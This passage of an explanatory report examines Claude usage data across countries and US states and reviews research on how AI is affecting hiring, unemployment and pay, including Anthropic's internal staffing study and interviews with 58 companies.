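Income matters much more between countries. A 1% higher GDP per person goes with 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country ten times richer than another would have about five times its use. Anthropic included only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample, so the figure is weak evidence about the countries that use Claude least.

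People use Claude most often for work, but coursework makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries than in richer ones, and personal use makes up a smaller share. Indonesia has the highest share of coursework use of any country.

Cost is one likely reason. A student can finish an assignment on a free account, while someone building software may soon need a paid one. People in richer countries may also have more free time and better internet access for casual questions. Another possible reason is that poorer countries are at an earlier stage of adoption, and their users are still mostly students and technical specialists. This would explain why Anthropic sometimes finds more complex requests in poorer countries, even though richer countries use Claude more.

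People in countries with higher use also tend to automate less, bring shorter tasks and leave fewer decisions to Claude. In the spring survey, people's estimates of how much of their work AI could already do were about ten percentage points lower in high-income countries than elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that AI may replace a larger part of workers' daily tasks in poorer countries. But Claude's users there may be less typical of their country's workers, which could also explain the difference.

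Anthropic argues that countries with more educated populations may be better placed to benefit from AI, regardless of how much they use it. Its evidence is a correlation between the schooling level of prompts and that of answers, which isn't enough to establish this. Income and education are also correlated, and neither necessarily causes higher use directly. Among US states, the link between the schooling level of prompts and the amount of use disappears after controlling for income and other features of use.

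### Are the gaps closing?

In the January report, Anthropic estimated that use per person could even out across US states in two to five years, about ten times faster than important technologies spread in the 20th century. The estimate assumes that every state is moving towards an index of 1:

this quarter's index = (last quarter's index)^β

The coefficient β lies between 0 and 1. Each quarter, a state's distance from 1, measured in logarithms, is multiplied by β, so it halves in ln(0.5) ÷ ln(β) quarters. With β at 0.77, that is 0.693 ÷ 0.261, or about 2.65 quarters (eight months). A state that starts at 2 would be at about 1.41 after eight months and 1.19 after 16. It would never reach 1, so a practical target is the time needed to close 90% of the gap.

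| β | Half the gap closes in | 90% of the gap closes in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| 0.86 | 14 months | 3.8 years |
| 0.89 | 18 months | 4.9 years |
| 0.99 | 17 years | 57 years |

The last row is the benchmark for 20th-century technologies. The first row comes from simply comparing states' indexes in August and November 2025, and it is probably too optimistic because some states look unusually high in any one sample by chance. Most of those will look more normal in the next sample, even if nobody's habits have changed.

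Anthropic tried to remove this effect by using each state's mix of occupations to predict its August index. That mix comes from a separate source, so it shouldn't share the sample's random errors. This method gave the estimates of slower convergence, 0.86 and 0.89, depending on whether larger states counted for more. Both are uncertain, and the 0.86 isn't statistically distinguishable from 1, which would mean no convergence.

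A deeper problem is that the model assumes every state will end up with the same use per person, while the report finds that a state's mix of occupations largely determines its use. Virginia will probably still have more programmers than Mississippi in five years, so the two states should settle at different levels of use unless people in other occupations start using Claude as much as programmers do.

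Part of the convergence may also come from programmers switching products. The index counts use of Claude.ai, so a programmer who moves from chat to Claude Code lowers their state's index even if they use Claude just as much. The size of this effect is unclear, because Anthropic reports that programming's share of chat fell by 18% between August and February, but the shares it published for those months (36% and 35%) differ by much less.

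By February 2026, convergence had slowed. Anthropic repeated the calculation and now expected convergence to take five to nine years, with the shorter estimate giving more weight to larger states. If "roughly equal" means closing 90% of the gap, those times correspond to β values of about 0.89 and 0.94. The top five states' share of population-adjusted use, ranked by the index, still fell from 30% in August to 24% in February. Six months of data are a weak basis for a nine-year forecast, but they suggest that convergence will take longer than the January estimate.

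The gap in use between countries has widened slightly. It barely changed between August and November 2025, but by February 2026 the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. Super Bowl advertisements may have contributed by raising use in the US.

The index compares a country's Claude use with everyone else's, so it can fall even when people in that country are using Claude more. If Claude use doubled worldwide and one country's use grew by 80%, that country's index would fall by a tenth.

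## What has happened to workers in the most exposed jobs?

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, unemployment among US workers in the occupations where Claude does the most work has not measurably risen relative to that of other workers. The clearest change is that employers have hired fewer people aged 22 to 25 in those occupations, though economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. The evidence on pay is limited and contradictory.

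### Why heavy use doesn't settle who gains

When AI makes workers faster, an employer can keep output the same with fewer people or produce more with the same people. Suppose a firm's ten programmers finish 20 projects a year, and AI doubles their speed. If lower prices attract orders for 30 projects, the firm needs only seven or eight programmers. With 40 orders it keeps all ten, and with 60 it needs 15. Data on how programmers use Claude can't show how much software customers will buy.

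AI can also change which workers a firm wants. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates the effect of higher productivity on the whole firm from the change in what each type of worker does. A firm could want more staff overall but fewer juniors.

Workers may even gain because of the tasks AI can't do. Gans and Goldfarb's bottleneck argument is based on an O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of each task in a job instead of adding it, so one badly done task spoils the whole result.

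In a hypothetical job with four tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. AI does any task it takes over exactly as well as the worker did, and the worker spreads the saved time over the remaining tasks.

| Tasks AI does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| One | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Two | 4 | 4 |
| Three | 8 | 4 |

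The worker becomes more valuable as AI takes over the first two tasks, and stays valuable after the third. If AI then learned to do the last task as well as a person who spends all day on it, the firm would no longer need the worker. Massenkoff and McCrory cite Gans and Goldfarb for the idea that job losses might appear only once AI has reached every task in a job. A more valuable worker won't necessarily earn more, because pay depends on how many other people can do the remaining work.

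When firms need fewer workers, they may cut hiring before they lay people off, as suggested by earlier research cited in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). Current workers may then keep their jobs while people looking for a first job have more trouble finding one, and layoff counts don't include those job seekers.

### Who works in the exposed occupations?

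Massenkoff and McCrory use "observed exposure" to measure how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude. They compared workers in the top quarter of exposure with the 30% of workers whose occupations score zero, using data on workers from August to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The exposed workers earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. They were also 16 percentage points more likely to be women.

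These differences partly reflect the comparison group, which includes cooks, dishwashers and bartenders. The gap between exposed workers and the average worker would be smaller. The exposed group ranges from data entry keyers to financial analysts, and more than four-fifths of its members have no graduate degree.

The people whose tasks Claude does aren't always the people who use it. Women are over-represented in the exposed occupations but were only 12% of respondents to Anthropic's user survey. A company can automate customer service through the API without any of its representatives using Claude. The company then gets the time savings, while the representatives bear any risk to their jobs.

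### Has unemployment risen?

Massenkoff and McCrory looked for job losses in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. They chose unemployment as their main outcome because unemployed people want work and haven't found it, whereas a fall in job openings for one role may be offset by new openings in a related one.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed:

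effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

If unemployment rose from 3% to 3.6% among exposed workers and from 5% to 5.4% among unexposed ones, the estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or 0.2 percentage points. The actual estimate was a small increase, indistinguishable from zero.

The test can detect a relative increase in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. That is enough to rule out a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", which would double unemployment in the most exposed quarter of the workforce from 3% to 6%. The test would also easily detect an extreme case in which everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job. Those workers make up 40% of the top quarter, so unemployment in that quarter would rise to 43%.

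Smaller job losses could go unnoticed. A quarter of the US workforce is more than 40 million people, so a rise in unemployment just too small to detect would mean about 400,000 more people out of work.

The method also assumes that, without AI, unemployment in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. That assumption can fail, as it did when the pandemic hit the unexposed group much harder. If restaurants and building sites laid off workers for reasons unrelated to AI, the comparison would hide some of the harm AI did to office workers. It would also miss any increase in unemployment that AI caused equally in both groups.

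Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, reports that McCrory repeated the analysis in July with newer figures and again found no worsening for exposed workers relative to others.

### Are employers hiring fewer young people?

Unemployment is a poor measure of what happens to people starting their careers. Many have never had a job, so the survey records no occupation for them, and those who give up looking don't count as unemployed. So Massenkoff and McCrory also measured how many workers aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month.

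Starts in unexposed occupations held steady at about 2% a month, while starts in the most exposed ones fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the job-finding rate in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. The two groups visibly separated only in 2024, so the average probably understates the later drop. Workers over 25 showed no such decline. (TechInformed notes that Anthropic corrected the chart on 8 March because it had swapped the labels of the two groups.)

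The 14% figure is barely statistically significant, and it is one of several results. If AI had no effect, four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one "significant" result almost a fifth of the time. The people who weren't hired may also have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately.

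#### The Stanford payroll data

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide more precise evidence from a larger sample in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses records from the payroll company ADP on millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

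The 19% gap is measured against employment among less exposed young workers, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Suppose employment in both groups started at 100. If it grew to 110 among less exposed workers, a 19% gap would put exposed employment at 89, a fall of 11%. If it grew to 120, exposed employment would be 97, a fall of only 3%. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs.

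*年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese article on the study, reports that the gap on the same measure was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in 11 months. An earlier version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) gave 16%, but that figure was adjusted for what was happening at each firm, so it isn't directly comparable.

The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for interest rates and remote work, so a slump in tech hiring after the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. The declines are concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces human tasks, while employment is flat or rising where it mostly complements workers. We would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, but the 2025 version of the paper took the distinction between replacing and complementing workers from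 the Anthropic Economic Index, where the line between automation and augmentation is debatable.

Other findings weaken the case. The gap shrinks when researchers control for education. Exposed occupations hire many graduates, so a few bad years for graduates in general would hurt employment in those occupations whatever AI did. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. 冷眸 adds that the newest results depend more on the choice of model once the researchers account for each firm's overall hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early descriptive indicators rather than causal estimates.

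The timing also raises doubt about AI's role. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites other studies that found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the US and the UK from 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so AI is unlikely to have started the decline, even if it later made the decline worse.

#### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu looked for the effect among people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, because it should be easiest to find in that group. This group's unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because a whole graduating class starts looking for work at once. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared summer 2026 with earlier summers.

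Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among young graduates didn't spike, and didn't rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included the "sidelined unemployed", people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. Including this group raises the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it does so in other years too. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

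This is hard to reconcile with a collapse in graduate hiring, but it doesn't contradict the payroll data. If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a shop instead, employment in exposed occupations is lower, but the graduate isn't unemployed. The survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, so a modest increase in unemployment among a narrow group could go undetected. If both results are right, young people shut out of exposed jobs are mostly finding other work or studying for longer. The harm would then appear later, in their pay and careers, and Fairlie and Wu's measure wouldn't capture it.

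### Has pay changed?

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, is the most direct test of pay with Index data. It splits 321 occupations into two groups at an observed exposure score of 0.5. The exposed group has 5.8 million workers, or 3.7% of the labour force. Edlich and Slok compare wages and employment from 2015 to 2025 and report that real wages in exposed occupations grew 6.7% less after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment.

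Their equation compares wage levels, so the 6.7% is a total difference, not a yearly one. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay, but they don't measure any firm's gains. They also acknowledge that the aftermath of the pandemic may have affected the result. If restaurants and warehouses had to raise pay quickly to fill vacancies, pay in exposed office jobs would have fallen behind even without AI.

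The finding that employment didn't change has a margin of error running from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%, so it doesn't rule out large effects in either direction.

The breakdown by type of worker is even less reliable. Edlich and Slok report that pay fell most in exposed service jobs, by 24.3%, but that group contains only about 22 occupations, few of which are likely to be highly exposed. Another of their estimates implies that employment in exposed jobs in the second-lowest wage quarter fell by about 41%. A loss that large would be hard to miss, which suggests that the smaller groups don't give reliable estimates.

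The Stanford payroll study conflicts with Apollo's result and suggests that adjustment has come through employment rather than base pay. A change in the mix of workers can't easily explain the conflict, because hiring fewer juniors, who earn less, should raise the average wage in an occupation. Apollo's result is weak evidence that AI has cut pay until someone reproduces it with data on individual workers.

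### What about programmers?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of computer programmers, the most exposed occupation, to fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034, according to TechInformed. The bureau expects a 5% fall for customer service representatives, but 7% growth for medical records specialists, even though AI tools are making part of that job more efficient.

Massenkoff and McCrory found that each additional 10 points of observed exposure is associated with 0.6 points less projected job growth over the decade. For an occupation with 75% exposure, such as programming, that is 4.5 points less than for one with none. They consider the relationship slight and note that the government's past forecasts have been little better than extending existing trends. The projection for programmers excludes software developers, so it doesn't necessarily mean fewer people will write software.

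#### Anthropic's own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies Anthropic, which uses AI far more than most companies. By August 2026, the agents its employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked.

Juniors fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires to 9% since early 2025, and from 21% of its technical staff to 14%, according to the study's main hiring figures, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The company also tripled in size. Technical staff fell from 61% of employees to 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. The next table applies these shares to a company that started with 100 employees.

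| | Before | After, with three times the staff | After, with no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Technical staff | 61 | 168 | 56 |
| Junior technical staff | 13 | 24 | 8 |

Anthropic has grown so rapidly that, by this estimate, it has around 80% more junior technical staff than before, even though their share fell by a third. A company that changed its hiring in the same way without growing would have almost 40% fewer.

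Not all of the change is due to AI, since a growing company may want more experienced people anyway. The best evidence that AI played a part comes from an internal survey in April 2026. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, another Chinese report.

Output per person rose sharply. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that engineers saved 5.1 times as many changes to the company's code as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters added much more code afterwards. The engineers chose when to adopt, so some may have started using agents just as they began a large project. The company later deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's,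 which is mildly reassuring about its quality. But Anthropic acknowledges that more code doesn't necessarily mean better code or better business results.

The study also gives some support to the bottleneck argument. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the limit on what agents can produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees spend 22% of their time managing agents, up from 10%, and the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*).

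Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a plan, which favours experienced people. The study's key findings cover hiring and output but not pay, so they don't show whether people with the more valued skills earn more.

Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the report's motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing, and a company that sells AI agents benefits from showing that they do most of its work. Its staff also have unusually strong reasons to use Claude heavily. The study is better evidence of what can happen at a company that uses AI extremely heavily than of what is happening at a typical employer.

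### What 58 companies said about jobs

Anthropic's customers are a little closer to typical. Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude for *Working with AI* (not the Microsoft study of Copilot with the same title). They heard about few layoffs but a lot of reduced hiring. According to Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company eliminated the position.

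Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without hiring the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after it had an AI agent check documents against its rules. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could use AI to query the company's data themselves.

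"Hiring less" here means hiring fewer people than the company would have hired without AI, a number nobody can observe. One start-up said it would need four times as many people without AI, but with four times the payroll it might never have launched. Even without AI, some of these jobs would not have existed.

The interviews also suggest that US figures leave out some of the losses. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that contractors, especially those abroad, were the first to come under pressure. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that nine companies had cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. When a US company ends a contract with programmers in another country, US unemployment doesn't change.

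Employers seem to be getting most of the benefit. Among uses of AI with a clear gain, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% directly benefited employees and 1% gave them more rest. The figures may understate the benefit to employees, because some don't tell their managers how much time they save. One executive found that staff hadn't mentioned saving ten hours a week, which they wanted to spend walking their dogs.

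The two-thirds figure can't be applied to US employers in general, because Anthropic chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy, and all of them had already decided to pay for Claude. But it agrees with the investment bank Goldman Sachs's findings from late 2025, reported by Fortune (2025). Goldman found no link between AI exposure and jobs across the economy, but companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply.

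Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argues that AI has been a convenient scapegoat because, until December 2025, it wasn't good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. This objection applies more to public announcements than to anonymous interviews, where managers have less reason to impress investors.

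#### Where will experienced workers come from?

Hiring fewer juniors saves money now, but it may leave companies short of experienced people later. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question by writing database queries and defending the results. If executives run the queries, junior analysts don't get that practice. Juniors may also be getting less informal teaching. In Anthropic's December 2025 study of its own engineers, one said they were sad that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often.

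A single company has little reason to solve this problem, because it can hire people whom other companies have trained. If most companies do this, there will be fewer trained people to hire. Some companies are trying alternatives. At one law firm in the 58-company study, junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together so that the juniors still learn to spot mistakes.

In the spring 2026 survey of Claude users, over a third of respondents put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year above 60%, according to Anthropic. About 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job, slightly below the rate at which US workers normally lose jobs. Of that 10%, 38% gave AI as a reason, or about 4% of all respondents.

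These fears don't match the evidence very well. The payroll data and company interviews are both about juniors who don't get hired, while the survey question was about juniors who lose their jobs. People may be projecting a general worry about young workers onto colleagues whose jobs are fairly safe.

### McCrory and Amodei

Two of Anthropic's leaders read the situation differently. Peter McCrory, the head of economics, argued in a July 2026 essay that AI had not significantly affected the US labour market. According to Lichtenberg's summary of the essay, unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was roughly one job opening per unemployed person, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest in decades. McCrory didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment over the following year.

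McCrory attributes this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. Every occupation in O*NET has at least one task Claude does not handle, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors. On this view, AI raises the value of skilled workers' labor by making them more productive. McCrory accepts that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has softened.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In a January 2026 essay, he described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". An Anthropic policy paper makes the weaker claim that AI may become a general substitute for labour if its capabilities keep advancing.

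Amodei has changed his position more than once. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. A month later he said that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology. If workers do become ten times as productive, they can all keep their jobs only if customers buy ten times as much. That is conceivable for software, which many small businesses currently can't afford to have custom-made, but much less so for payroll or tax returns.

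So far the data fit McCrory's account better. Unemployment is nowhere near 10%, and the gap for young workers is far from 50%. If the gap in the Stanford data kept growing by four points every 11 months, it would reach 50% around the middle of 2033, three years after Amodei's five-year period ends. To reach 50% within that period, it would have to grow almost twice as fast. This comparison favors the prediction, because the Stanford figure covers only the more exposed occupations and measures a gap with other young workers rather than jobs lost.

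But McCrory's figures might make the lack of unemployment today seem like better evidence about the future than it is. In the bottleneck model, workers do well as long as AI can't do one important task, and can lose their jobs soon after it learns to. Amodei's warning is about AI that can do that last task too. Both he and McCrory should expect few layoffs until then, so it is more useful to ask how quickly AI is learning the remaining tasks. McCrory also concedes that if AI begins to automate innovation, standard economic models allow for much more drastic outcomes.
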